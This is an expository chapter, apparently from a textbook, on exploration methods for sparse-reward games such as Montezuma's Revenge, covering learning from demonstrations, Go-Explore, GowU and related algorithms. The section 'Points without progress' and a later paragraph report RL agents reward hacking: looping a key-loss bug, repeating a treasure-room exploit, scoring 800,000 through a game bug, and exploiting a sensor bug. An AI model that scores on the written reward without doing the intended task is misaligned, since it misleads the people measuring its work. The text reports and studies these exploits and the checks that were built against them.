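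So a game can seem easy to people partly because its designer used pictures they recognize. Arumugam and colleagues define sparsity relative to the agent's starting policy, and by that definition the first key is a much less sparse reward for a person than for an untrained network. The experiment doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Twenty minutes is still far less than the 39 days a deep Q-network played Montezuma's Revenge without scoring. The games differ, so the comparison is loose, but people probably also keep some useful assumptions when the pictures are unfamiliar, and they remember what they have tried.

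An agent can pick up some of this knowledge from the game itself. Lintunen and Machado took a version of Wayfarer from after 0.4 percent of its training frames, when it had seen only the first room, and placed it in rooms it had never visited. Without any reward from the new rooms, one of its learned skills still moved right and climbed down ladders, and another moved left and used ropes. Both avoided skulls. The researchers picked these two skills as illustrations, so the test doesn't show how often such transfer happens.

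### Points without progress

The score in Montezuma's Revenge is meant to measure progress through the pyramid. Once agents could explore well enough to collect points regularly, some found ways to score without getting further through it. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing the intended task.

Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś (2018), in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge*, used recorded expert games to help train an agent. In ordinary play, a typical policy averaged 27,052 points and completed the first level in 60 percent of its games. The average excludes games in which it exploited a previously unreported bug to score more than 100,000, with a maximum of 804,900. If agents were ranked by their single best game, the bug would put this one above every other agent in the table, with more than ten times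 the 74,500 points of Salimans and Chen.

Mhammedi and Cohan had to handle a different bug during GowU's exploration. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If Panama Joe jumps left from the rope and touches the skull's platform, the game takes a key from him and gives a reward, as if he had used the key properly. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the search could repeatedly fetch it, lose it at the platform and collect the points without leaving the level.

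GowU is especially vulnerable to such a loop because it always continues from the copies with the highest score. To block the loop, Mhammedi and Cohan added a check that runs whenever the agent earns points. The check compares a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room, then tests for the sudden movement of a jump from the rope. If both conditions are met, it marks that copy of the game as dead, and the search replaces it with one that earned its points normally.

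The final tests also needed a filter, because a well-known exploit lets the agent stay in a treasure room and collect 1,000 points again and again by repeating the same actions. The test program discards any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000. A shorter streak still counts, so a score could in principle include up to 29,000 points from one such streak.

Other behaviour is harder to classify. Instead of fetching keys from distant rooms, some of the highest-scoring GowU policies walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key reappears, which can complete levels faster. Mhammedi and Cohan accept this as a feature of the game, because some levels require the first room's key more than once. But the loop at the skull's platform relies on the same reappearing key, and both behaviours raise the score, so the researchers had to decide which was cheating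 by checking whether the agent moved on to the next level.

The score in Montezuma's Revenge had at least three loopholes, even though points are so rare that most early agents never earned any. Those agents missed the loopholes only because they could not get far enough in the game to reach them. Exploits like these are often associated with dense rewards, where a designer adds points for intermediate steps and the agent collects them for their own sake.

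## Montezuma's Revenge learned from one recorded game

Montezuma's Revenge is much easier for an agent to learn if a person first shows it a route to the points. Salimans and Chen used a single recorded game, or *demonstration*, which lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500. They were novices at the game, so they recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes.

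The agent learns from the game's score by ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses the recording only for places to start and does not copy the recorded actions.

### Starting near the end

The *backward algorithm* works as follows:

1. Save the full state of the game throughout the recording, and set the starting point near the end.
2. Let many copies of the agent play on from saved states at or just before that point.
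3. Count an episode as a success if the agent earns at least as many points as the human player did from the same state onwards.
4. Update the policy with PPO after each batch of play.
5. When at least 20 percent of episodes succeed, move the starting point slightly earlier. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

To learn the route to the first key, the agent starts right in front of the key and needs only one jump. Once it can do that, it starts halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. Each stage adds a short unfamiliar stretch to a route that the agent can already finish. (If the recording contains no more points after the starting point, every episode counts as a success, so the start moves back until there is something to earn.)

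Other researchers had already started episodes from recorded states, but they had not moved the starting point backward from the end of the recording to the beginning. Salimans and Chen found this order vital for getting any benefit from the recording. On Montezuma's Revenge, they also had to use the agent's success rate to determine when to move the starting point, because a schedule fixed in advance did not work well.

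### From exponential to quadratic

Salimans and Chen explain the benefit with a task structured like the combination lock, where random play needs about 2ᴺ attempts for N positions.

Working backwards with resets cuts this to at most two attempts per position, but the successful attempts get longer as the start moves back. A wrong choice costs a single step, while a successful attempt from k positions before the end takes k steps. The total number of steps is therefore at most

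N + (1 + 2 + … + N) = N + N(N + 1)/2

Learning from the recorded starting points takes 230 steps with 20 positions and 1,325 with 50. Random play takes about two million steps on average with just 20 positions. A policy-gradient agent needs several successes before it reliably repeats an action, but if that number stays roughly constant, the total still grows with the square of the number of positions. In simulations with 20 runs per setting, learning time did grow quadratically when the agent used the recorded starting points, and exponentially when it didn't.

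The argument assumes that the agent can reset the game to any recorded state, and that what it learned about the later part still applies when it arrives there from an earlier start. Position 12 on the lock is always the same state, but in Montezuma's Revenge the agent almost never reaches the exact recorded state, partly because its actions are somewhat random. It therefore has to recognise that a slightly different state calls for the same behaviour.

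The agent also has to become more reliable as the route gets longer. To succeed 20 percent of the time on a 500-step lock, it must choose correctly 99.7 percent of the time at each step, but it also needs some randomness to discover the next action. Salimans and Chen had to tune the amount of randomness carefully, because the agent made too many mistakes to match the recorded score when there was too much and stopped learning when there was too little.

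### A high score that breaks easily

The trained agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes. Much of its play mirrored the recording, but it picked up more diamonds. It also used the reappearing key, which Salimans and Chen had not known about.

Training took 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not repeat it to see how consistent the method was. The agent averaged about 10,000 with sticky actions, which shows how much its score depends on precise control. When they instead replaced 1 percent of its actions with random ones, it averaged 8,400. Up to 30 idle moves at the start made little difference, so the agent could cope with a changed start but not with repeated disturbances.

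The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen found no settings that got the agent through the whole recording. They suspect that these games are harder to make out on screen, because they had trouble playing at the agent's low resolution themselves and larger networks helped somewhat.

### Why copying the player fails

A simpler idea is to imitate the recorded player. *Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning to train a network to predict which action the player chose on each screen. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, using five games of Montezuma's Revenge played by a person. The cloned policy averaged 576 points, while the person had scored between 32,300 and 34,900.

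Each recorded game contained about 3,590 decisions. A clone that picks the recorded action 99.9 percent of the time would play only about 3 percent of games without deviating. Many deviations are harmless, but one at the edge of a platform can kill the character.

The clone's accuracy also applies only to screens like those in the recording. After a mistake, it sees situations the player never encountered, where it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the recorded route. Suppose the clone leaves the route with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns. On average, it spends about 5 steps off the route in a 100-step game and about 19 in a 200-step game, so doubling the game's length nearly quadruples the number of steps off the route.

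Garmulewicz and colleagues saw an agent get lost in this way in Pitfall, even though it also learned by trial and error. The recorded game it learned from reached a perfect score without going underground. When the agent fell to the lower level, it could not get back.

In one remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, an expert shows what to do in the situations that the learner itself reaches, so the expert must be available throughout training. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this help, because the agent practises recovering from its own mistakes.

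### Combining recordings with trial and error

Hester and colleagues developed *DQfD*, a deep Q-network that starts by training only on the recordings. Q-learning alone would go wrong here, because the recordings contain no information about actions the player never took. The network may assign those actions high values by accident, and the maximum in the update then spreads the errors to earlier states. DQfD therefore adds a penalty whenever another action's value comes within a fixed margin of the value of the recorded action:

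penalty = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + margin(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the player's action. The margin is 0 for that action and 0.8 for all others. The agent then starts to play and learns from a mixture of its own experience and the recordings, which stay in its memory permanently.

On Montezuma's Revenge, DQfD averaged about 4,700 points, compared with 576 for cloning the same games and 0.1 for a similar agent without recordings. It still scored far below the player. Putting the recordings in the agent's memory without the penalty helped much less, so the penalty was important to the method. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) introduced a successor, Ape-X DQfD. A version with a deeper network matched or beat the best recorded score on 34 of 42 Atari games.

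Garmulewicz and colleagues added recorded decisions to an actor-critic agent:

loss = actor-critic loss − (λ/k) · Σ wᵢ · log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over k recorded decisions, and λ sets their overall influence. In the best version, the weight wᵢ is the return the player went on to earn minus the return the agent predicts for itself, or 0 if that difference is negative. The agent therefore stops copying a decision once it expects to do at least as well as the player. When λ was high, the agent fit the recordings too closely and scored lower.

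The average of 27,052 came from 14 recordings that covered only the first level, although the agent often continued into the second. The policy behind that average beat the best recording in 16 percent of its games, and the policy from the best run did so in 86 percent. The recordings differed from those that Hester and colleagues cloned, so the comparison with 576 is not controlled. The DQfD experiment was controlled, and it supports the same conclusion with a smaller gain.

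### Learning from videos

Both methods require a record of which buttons the player pressed and which rewards followed. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) used ordinary videos, which contain neither. The videos also differed from the agent's screen in size and colour, and some had added text.

The researchers first trained a network to recognise the same moment of the game in different videos. It learned by estimating how far apart in time two frames of a video were, and how far a frame was from a snippet of sound. Sounds helped because the game plays them at important events such as picking up a key.

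The researchers then took one video and placed a checkpoint every 16 frames. The agent earned 0.5 whenever its screen was similar enough, by the network's measure, to one of the next two checkpoints. This turned the sparse reward of Montezuma's Revenge into a dense one without hand-written rules about ladders or keys. When they compared raw pixels instead, the agent made no progress.

| Method | What it needs | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
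|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded actions | 576 |
| DQfD | Recorded actions and rewards | about 4,700 |
| Expert-augmented actor-critic | Recorded actions and rewards | 27,052 |
| Ape-X DQfD | Recorded actions and rewards | 29,384 |
| Video checkpoints alone | Four videos | 37,233 |
| Video checkpoints and game score | Four videos and the game's rewards | 58,175 |
| Backward algorithm | One recording with saved game states, resets and the game's rewards | 74,500 |

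The scores give only a rough ranking because Garmulewicz and colleagues list the backward algorithm's result as a maximum and the others as averages. The amount of training also varied, by their count, from 200 million steps for DQfD to 2.5 billion for Ape-X DQfD.

### When every episode starts differently

Montezuma's Revenge always begins in the same room with the same layout, so an agent can do well by following one route closely. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) built eight tasks in simulated 3D rooms where the objects, colours and positions change every episode. In one task, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a pedestal and carry the ball to a sensor. This opens a door to an apple, which gives the reward.

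The R2D3 agent remembers earlier observations and learned from 100 recordings per task. It learned six of the eight tasks and matched or exceeded the average human player on four. Cloning, DQfD (which lacks such a memory) and R2D3 without recordings learned none, even though the agents that practised had at least 10 billion steps. Adding random prior networks, which had worked well on Deep Sea, did not help R2D3 without recordings earn any reward.

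The recordings helped most when they made up a very small share of the training data. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a larger share may make the agent memorise the recordings instead of learning to handle new layouts.

The recordings also changed how the agent explored. In a task where it had to push a block onto a sensor, R2D3 was already moving the blocks after 5 billion steps, long before it regularly earned the reward. The agent without recordings wandered around the room and rarely touched the blocks. R2D3 failed on the two tasks that demanded the most memory, a problem the recordings could not fix.

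### Letting another policy play the first part

The backward algorithm needs resets to start from a promising state, but an agent can also reach one by playing. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a *guide policy* plays the first h steps of each episode and the learner plays the rest. The guide policy can come from demonstrations, earlier training or a hand-written program. As the learner improves, h shrinks until the learner plays the whole episode.

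Simply copying the guide's policy to the learner works badly for actor-critic agents, because the critic still has to learn from scratch and its poor early predictions can ruin the copied policy.

Uchendu and colleagues prove that Jump-Start can avoid the exponential cost of epsilon-greedy exploration on the combination lock. The proof assumes that the guide reaches the important states often enough. At every step and for every state,

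P(best policy is in the state) ≤ C · P(guide is in the state)

With S states, A actions and H steps, and leaving out constants, the learner's expected loss after T episodes is then at most

C · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2)

Getting within ε of the best return therefore takes about C² · H⁵ · S · A² / ε² episodes. This rate is for a more careful exploration rule than epsilon-greedy, but epsilon-greedy also gives a polynomial rate. The theorem covers a simplified version of the method that learns one step at a time, starting with the last.

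The assumption concerns only which states the guide visits, so in principle the guide may choose bad actions in them. On the lock, however, the guide can reach later positions only by making correct presses. A guide that is right 90 percent of the time reaches the last position of a 20-step lock with probability 0.9¹⁹, so C is about 7. For 50 steps, C is about 175. A random guide on the 20-step lock has a C of 524,288, and the amount of training needed is again exponential in the lock's length. The theorem is therefore useful only when a fairly good guide is available.

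The researchers tested Jump-Start on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only when it lifted a particular object. The table shows success rates in percent. QT-Opt is a Q-learning method for robots, here with the demonstrations added to its memory, and AW-Opt combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Jump-Start used QT-Opt as its learner.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | QT-Opt | AW-Opt | Jump-Start |
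|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 29 | 44 | 54 |
| 200 | 16 | 44 | 44 | 52 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 15 | 42 | 52 |
| 20,000 | 48 | 27 | 55 | 55 |

Jump-Start's advantage was greatest with few demonstrations, and with 20,000 demonstrations it no longer outperformed AW-Opt. On the task of lifting any object, Jump-Start succeeded 91 percent of the time with 20 demonstrations, while QT-Opt alone never succeeded.

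In simulated medium and large mazes, Jump-Start scored 0 when its guide had learned from only 1,000 recorded moves, probably because such a weak guide rarely got near the goal. With 100,000 moves, it scored about 87 out of 100 in one medium maze, compared with 33 for the same learner without Jump-Start.

In the grasping tasks, choosing h at random in each episode worked about as well as shrinking it gradually, but in that maze it scored only 56. This fits Salimans and Chen's finding that the order matters, although it seems to matter less in some tasks.

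### Do demonstrations limit the agent to human solutions?

Some agents trained on human play go beyond what people already do, contrary to a common objection. The evidence supports the objection for cloning, which Hester and colleagues report did worse than the demonstrator in every game. But DQfD beat the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 games, and R2D3 solved one task in a way that none of its demonstrators had. The players stacked two blocks to keep a sensor pressed, while R2D3 found that pressing a block against the sensor in a precise way kept it active after the block was gone. This was a bug in the environment, so R2D3 was reward hacking, as was the expert-augmented agent that found the 800,000-point bug in Montezuma's Revenge.

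These agents could depart from the recordings because they also learned from the task's reward. The video checkpoints reward the agent for following the player's route, so an agent trained on them alone gets no extra reward for a better route that bypasses them. Adding the game's own reward probably reduced this problem, since it raised the score from 37,233 to 58,175.

Even an agent that learns only from the score may stay close to the human solution. The backward algorithm starts every episode on the recorded route, so the agent mostly discovers improvements near that route. It would still have to explore without help to find a very different strategy. The agent scored 4 percent higher than the recording it learned from, but expert players have reported scores about ten times as high.

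The demonstration also has to come from someone who can do the task, unless the agent can find and record a successful route itself, as Go-Explore does.

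## Go-Explore: remember a state, return to it, then explore

Go-Explore first searches a game for high-scoring routes without training a policy, then trains a policy using those routes as demonstrations. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it to avoid detachment and derailment, their names for two faults they suspected in earlier exploration methods.

### Two ways to lose a frontier

*Detachment* means that the agent stops visiting a promising area before exploring it properly. Suppose an agent earns a novelty bonus for entering new parts of a building, and the first room has a door on each side. The agent explores a few rooms on the left, which uses up the bonus there, and then happens to take the right-hand door. Everything on that side is new, so the policy shifts towards it, and the agent gradually forgets how to reach the last room it visited on the left. The rooms beyond that one are still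 unexplored, but the route to them no longer earns a bonus, so the agent has no reason to relearn it. Letting the bonus recover over time does not help much, because the agent can lose the same frontier again.

*Derailment* happens when the agent's random actions stop it from returning to a distant place. On a 500-step route where any random action is fatal, an agent using epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.01 survives in only 0.7 percent of episodes. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises this to 61 percent, but the agent then takes only one random action per 1,000 steps on average, so it hardly explores when it arrives. Starting with a high ε and lowering it during training has the same problem because the agent can reach the distant place only once it has almost stopped exploring.

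Policies that sample their actions do little better. Designers usually reward such a policy for varying its actions, but this reward applies equally in familiar and unfamiliar states. Neural networks also tend to be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data, so the policy may vary its actions least in unfamiliar states, where it should be exploring.

Go-Explore separates returning from exploring. The agent returns to a known state with as little randomness as possible and starts to explore only when it gets there.

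### The archive

The search keeps an *archive* of places it has reached. Each entry is a *cell*, a group of similar states that the search treats as one, and contains a saved game state and the actions that led to it. The archive starts with the opening state of the game, and the search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell at random, favouring those that the search has visited less often.
2. Restore the game state saved in that cell.
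3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action with probability 0.95.
4. Add every new cell to the archive. If the cell is already there, replace its entry when the new route has a higher score or is shorter.

The chance of picking a cell is proportional to

W = 1 / √(C + 1)

where C is the number of exploration rounds that have passed through the cell. A cell with C = 0 has a weight of 1, which falls to 0.5 after three rounds and 0.1 after 99. It never reaches zero, so the search can always come back to an old frontier.

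The repeated actions matter because an Atari agent acts about 15 times a second. If it chose a new direction each time, the character would mostly jitter on the spot. With a repeat probability of 0.95, the character keeps going for about 20 steps, or more than a second, before it changes direction.

The weight doesn't depend on the score, so a new cell enters the archive even if the agent lost points on the way there. This makes the search less vulnerable to deceptive rewards such as the small penalties in Pitfall, which led earlier agents to stand still.

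Go-Explore resembles the rule that opens a 20-step combination lock in 21 episodes, where the agent remembers its route and heads for an untried button. The agent can recognise every state of the lock exactly, but Atari screens rarely repeat, so Go-Explore needs a rule for which screens count as the same place.

### Cells from shrunken images

The basic version of Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a small grey image with only a few levels of brightness. Screens that produce the same image belong to the same cell. A pixel of the shrunken image with brightness p, from 0 to 255, gets the level d · p/255, rounded down, where d sets the number of levels.

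Suppose d is 8 and each pixel of the small image averages a block of 100 original pixels. A character covers 30 pixels with a brightness of 200 and walks from one block to the next against a black background:

| Character's pixels in left and right block | Average brightness | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 0 | 60 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 20 and 10 | 40 and 20 | 1 and 0 |
| 5 and 25 | 10 and 50 | 0 and 1 |

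The first two positions share a cell, and the third starts a new one. Small movements therefore don't fill the archive, while a longer walk counts as progress.

The right amount of shrinking varies between games and even within one. If the images are too coarse, whole rooms merge into a single cell and the search stalls. If they are too fine, almost every frame becomes a cell of its own. Go-Explore therefore regularly tries new image sizes and brightness levels on a sample of recent frames, and keeps the settings with the highest value of

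evenness / √( |n/T − 1| + 1 )

Here n is the number of cells the settings produce and T is the target number. Evenness measures how equally the frames are spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. Producing twice the target number of cells lowers the value by 29 percent. The search doesn't need a description of what a ladder or a key looks like.

### From a route to a policy

The search runs in a game without randomness, so each route is a list of actions that works only if the game responds exactly the same way. In a second phase, called *robustification*, Go-Explore trains a policy with sticky actions turned on. It uses the backward algorithm, with its own routes in place of a person's recording. Every policy learned from ten routes, each from a separate search of 2 billion frames. Training took another 10 billion frames in most games.

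The table lists six of the eleven games that Ecoffet and colleagues tested in full. The best earlier scores come only from results with sticky actions.

| Game | Average human | Best earlier agent | Route from the search | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
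| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The trained policies beat the average human in all eleven games. They also beat the best earlier agent in every game except Freeway, where both reached the maximum score. In several games the policy outscored the routes it learned from, because the second phase improves the details of play and can follow the best of the ten routes. In Gravitar and Venture it scored well below them, probably because those routes depended on precise timing that sticky actions disrupt.

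The difficulty in Skiing is credit assignment. The backward algorithm probably helps because it starts near the finish, where the penalty for a missed gate comes soon after the miss.

Ecoffet and colleagues then gave the search some knowledge of the games. They replaced the shrunken images with cells defined by the room number and the character's position, and for Montezuma's Revenge also by the level and the keys the character held. Small hand-written programs read this information from the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the search also favoured cells in later levels by dividing a cell's weight by ten for each level it was behind the furthest one reached.

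Go-Explore found all 255 rooms of Pitfall and reached the end of the third level of Montezuma's Revenge with searches half as long as before. The trained policies averaged 102,571 points in Pitfall, where the maximum is about 112,000, and 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million. A time limit of 400,000 frames restricted the agent's score. Without it, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play.

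The score in Montezuma's Revenge rose about 40-fold while the main search procedure stayed the same, so much of the remaining difficulty was in knowing which differences between screens matter.

### An object on a shelf

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which are behind latched doors. The agent controls each of the arm's nine joints independently and earns a reward only when the object is on the correct shelf.

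PPO alone never found a reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each. A second control added a novelty bonus of 1/√n for entering a cell for the nth time, and it found no reward either, in 40 runs of 2 billion frames each. It used the same cells as Go-Explore. Each cell recorded the gripper's position, whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf, and the positions of any door and latch.

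Go-Explore's search found a successful route in every run within 20 million frames. The second phase then produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs, or 99 percent, where "reliable" meant a sustained success rate above 98.5 percent. (In this phase the robot also lost a point if it took the object off the shelf again.)

The failed control offers some direct evidence of derailment. In all 20 runs examined, the robot touched the object with both fingers of its gripper at least once. In 18 of them, it did so less than a tenth as often as it touched the object with one finger, although using both fingers earned a larger bonus. So the agent had found a grasp and had an incentive to repeat it, but could not do so reliably. Random actions may have derailed it, as Ecoffet and colleagues believe, but an agent that was slow to learn precise finger movements would produce the same counts.

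### Returning without a reset

A robot in a real kitchen can't jump back to a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that developers already train most robots in simulators, where they can easily reset to a saved state, and that the final policy doesn't need resets. Even with resets, some tasks remain intractable, as Li's lower bounds show.

Another version of Go-Explore returns to a stored state by playing the game. It trains a policy that takes a target cell as an extra input. Distant targets are hard to learn to reach, so the agent gets the cells along the stored route one at a time. It earns 1 point for reaching the next cell or any of the nine after it, and 3 points for reaching the last cell on the route. Its actions become more random only when it gets stuck, and only until it makes progress again, so it avoids needless exploration along most of the route.

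With sticky actions throughout, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, far above the average human in both. The method can therefore work without resets. But these results also relied on the hand-designed cells, and with the same cells, the version with resets scored about 18 times as much in Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much in Pitfall. The gap might have narrowed with more training, since the scores were still rising when the runs ended.

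A policy that can head for a chosen cell is also useful for exploring. After each return, the agent chose at random between taking random actions, 100 at a time, and using its policy to head for other cells, including ones not yet in the archive. The policy discovered about four times as many cells as random actions did. It had no advantage at the start of training, but once it had learned to get past an obstacle, it could do so again elsewhere, while random actions had to succeed by luck each time.

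### Routes that depend on luck

Searching in a game without randomness can also produce routes that no policy could follow. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway. A distant overpass is safe but slow. In a simulator with resets, the search will probably find a way straight through the traffic, because it can save its progress after every lucky step. This route replaces the one over the overpass because it is shorter. The second phase then trains a policy on a crossing that works only for one arrangement of cars.

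The version that returns by playing is much less likely to make this mistake, because it faces different traffic on each attempt and can't keep its progress. It could also record how often it reaches each cell and avoid replacing a dependable route with a risky one. The version that uses resets could run the search several times with different traffic and keep only the routes that recur. Ecoffet and colleagues did not need either safeguard for their Atari games and tested neither. The highway problem therefore remains a concern for tasks with more randomness than sticky actions introduce.

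### Learning what counts as new

Two unrelated scenes can shrink to the same small image. The archive then keeps one and drops the other, along with anything the agent could reach only from the dropped scene. This brings back detachment, which the archive was supposed to prevent. In *Time-Myopic Go-Explore*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023) suspect that such conflicts explain why only 57 of 100 Go-Explore searches reached the second level of Montezuma's Revenge.

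Their alternative is a network that takes two screens and estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. It learns from the agent's own play, where the true number is known. The estimates are capped at, for instance, 20 steps, because they only need to show whether a state is far from everything in the archive. A new state is added if its estimated distance from every stored state exceeds a threshold.

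In one example, the threshold is 13 steps and the archive holds four states. The estimated distances from these to a new state are 7.9, 15.1, 12.6 and 18.7 steps. Two are below the threshold, so the search rejects the new state. Direction matters because climbing back up a cliff takes much longer than jumping off it, so the network estimates the distance from the stored state to the new one.

This archive never deletes an entry, so it can't lose a frontier by overwriting it, but it also can't replace a poor route with a better one. It must compare each new state with every stored one. These comparisons are least reliable in unfamiliar territory, where Höftmann and colleagues found that the time estimates degrade. They tested the method in three Atari games with 5 million frames per run, versus 2 billion in the original searches.

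### Regions the agent has walked around

Even with good cells, the search has to choose where to start next. Some later versions use a language model to make this choice. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds a bonus based on the shape of the explored area.

Suppose the agent has walked around a closed chamber without finding the door. It has visited the cells along the wall many times, so Go-Explore rarely picks them, although one of them may be next to the door. TopoExplore uses homology, a branch of mathematics that identifies holes in shapes, to find unvisited regions surrounded by visited cells. It divides a bonus among the cells on each region's border, and larger regions get a larger bonus. A cell's share shrinks after each attempt. Once every border cell has used up its attempts, the search treats the region as sealed and moves on.

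Carlson compared the two methods in 189 artificial worlds, with a million steps in each. TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. TopoExplore succeeded in 16 worlds where Go-Explore failed, and the reverse happened once. Where both succeeded, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore took 186,000. The code differed only in the bonus, so the bonus accounts for the difference. But Carlson also designed the benchmark and deliberately included enclosed chambers.

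In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus had no clear effect on the score. Within a room, the enclosed regions are mostly walls and platforms that the agent can't enter. Carlson therefore also applied the method to the map of rooms, but the agent surrounded an unvisited room in only 7 of 100 runs. The room was the same in six of those runs, and in five of the six the agent entered it sooner than it did without the bonus.

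### A population instead of an archive

Mhammedi and Cohan, at Google Research, dropped both the archive and the cells. Their method, GowU (short for Go-With-Uncertainty), searches with many copies of the game, which they call *particles*. For Montezuma's Revenge, it uses four groups of 32 and works in rounds:

1. Each particle picks a random action and mostly sticks to it for 5 to 15 steps. It stops early if it earns points or dies.
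2. The surviving particle with the highest score in the group is the winner. If several are tied, the winner is the one with the least familiar screen, as measured by the prediction error of random network distillation.
3. Particles that died restart as copies of the winner. The other survivors carry on from where they are.
4. If the whole group died, each particle rolls back to a checkpoint from one to three rounds earlier.
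5. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's position. A group whose best score is behind that of another group moves to the overall winner.

The rollback is for cases where no particle can avoid dying, such as midway through a fatal fall. The groups share one measure of familiarity, so once one group has explored a place, the others are less likely to explore it.

Mhammedi and Cohan explain the value of copying survivors with an older algorithm, Go-With-The-Winner (1994), which replaces dead particles with copies of randomly chosen survivors. Imagine a path with a fork at every step. One branch continues the path and the other leads into a trap, where two thirds of all further moves are fatal. Let x be the fraction of particles on the path. After one step, x/2 are still on it and x/2 have just entered a trap. Of the 1 − x that were already in traps, a third survive. After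 copying brings the population back to full size, the new fraction on the path is

x′ = (x/2) / ( x + (1 − x)/3 ) = 3x / (2 + 4x)

If all particles start on the path, the fraction on it goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.321, and levels off at 0.25. With 128 particles, about 32 stay on the path on average, however long the path is. A single random walker would complete a path of 50 forks with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, as on the combination lock. The number of particles needed grows only with the logarithm of the path's length.

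The calculation depends on wrong turns being deadly. In a large, empty and harmless area, no particles die, so the search relies on the measure of familiarity for direction. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed that measure and picked winners at random, the search never finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

GowU ranks particles by score first, which could be a weakness when the way to a large reward begins with a small loss. In Deep Sea, a particle that was penalized for moving right would rank below one that moved left without a penalty. In a deep enough grid, the group would therefore keep moving away from the treasure, whereas Go-Explore's archive would keep both positions.

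### What GowU achieved

GowU's searches in Montezuma's Revenge averaged 98,249 points after 400 million frames with sticky actions. Go-Explore's searches without domain knowledge averaged 24,758 points after 2 billion frames, even though they ran without sticky actions. GowU's trained policies averaged 196,312 points, but Go-Explore had scored almost nine times as much with hand-designed cells.

The original random network distillation agent used the same kind of novelty measure and scored 8,152, so a better novelty measure can't explain the gap. Mhammedi and Cohan attribute the gap to not training a policy during the search, because such a policy has to keep adapting to a changing bonus. But GowU also had resets and the earlier agent did not, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed. Searching with sticky actions also doesn't remove the highway problem,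 since a particle that survives by luck still keeps its progress.

GowU also solved three tasks for a simulated hand with 24 controllable joints. The trained policies drove in a nail with a hammer in 100 percent of attempts, opened a door in 98.1 percent and carried a ball to a target in 95.2 percent. A four-legged robot found its way through a large maze in 96.1 percent of attempts. The policies received only camera images as input, and the positions of objects or targets changed between episodes. Mhammedi and Cohan know of no earlier method that solved the hand tasks from images with sparse rewards and without demonstrations.

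However, the search had some help, and its reward in the hand tasks was not purely sparse. There, it received an extra point when the hand first touched the handle, the hammer or the ball. Losing contact afterwards counted as death, which kept the search focused on particles that were still holding on. Both signals came from the simulator's internal data. In the maze, a robot that flipped over counted as dead. In Pitfall, losing any points counted as death, and the researchers switched off the game's 20-minute timer. These aids are much simpler than a typical dense reward, and the second phase used only the original rewards.

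In the hand tasks, finding a solution took far fewer frames than learning to repeat it. Each policy learned from ten routes, so the table compares the frames needed for ten average searches with the median number of frames needed to train one policy.

| Task | Ten searches, million frames | Training, million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 0.3 | 9.9 |
| Door | 2.7 | 27.6 |
| Ball | 2.8 | 221.7 |
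| Maze | 101.6 | 119.2 |

Mhammedi and Cohan conclude that exploration has become the easier part. By this count, exploration and training are nearly equal in the maze, but the hand tasks show the same pattern as Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore, by contrast, used 20 billion frames for searching and 10 billion for training. A policy has to work from every position it might encounter, while a route has to work only once from one starting position. The gap between exploration and training is largest in the ball task, where the starting positions vary most.

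## Minecraft diamonds: human video or a learned world model

Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and turn them into tools, generates a new random world for each episode. Unlike a route through Montezuma's Revenge, where the pyramid never changes, a recorded route to a diamond is useless in the next episode. A Minecraft agent has to learn how to find and make things wherever it starts.

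### What a diamond requires

Diamonds lie deep underground, and mining them takes an iron pickaxe. The player first hits a tree to collect logs and crafts them into planks, sticks and a crafting table. These are enough for a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. Three pieces of cobblestone go into a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and eight more make a furnace to smelt the ore. Three iron ingots and two sticks then make the iron pickaxe. Dying or dropping the wrong item on the way can undo most of this progress.

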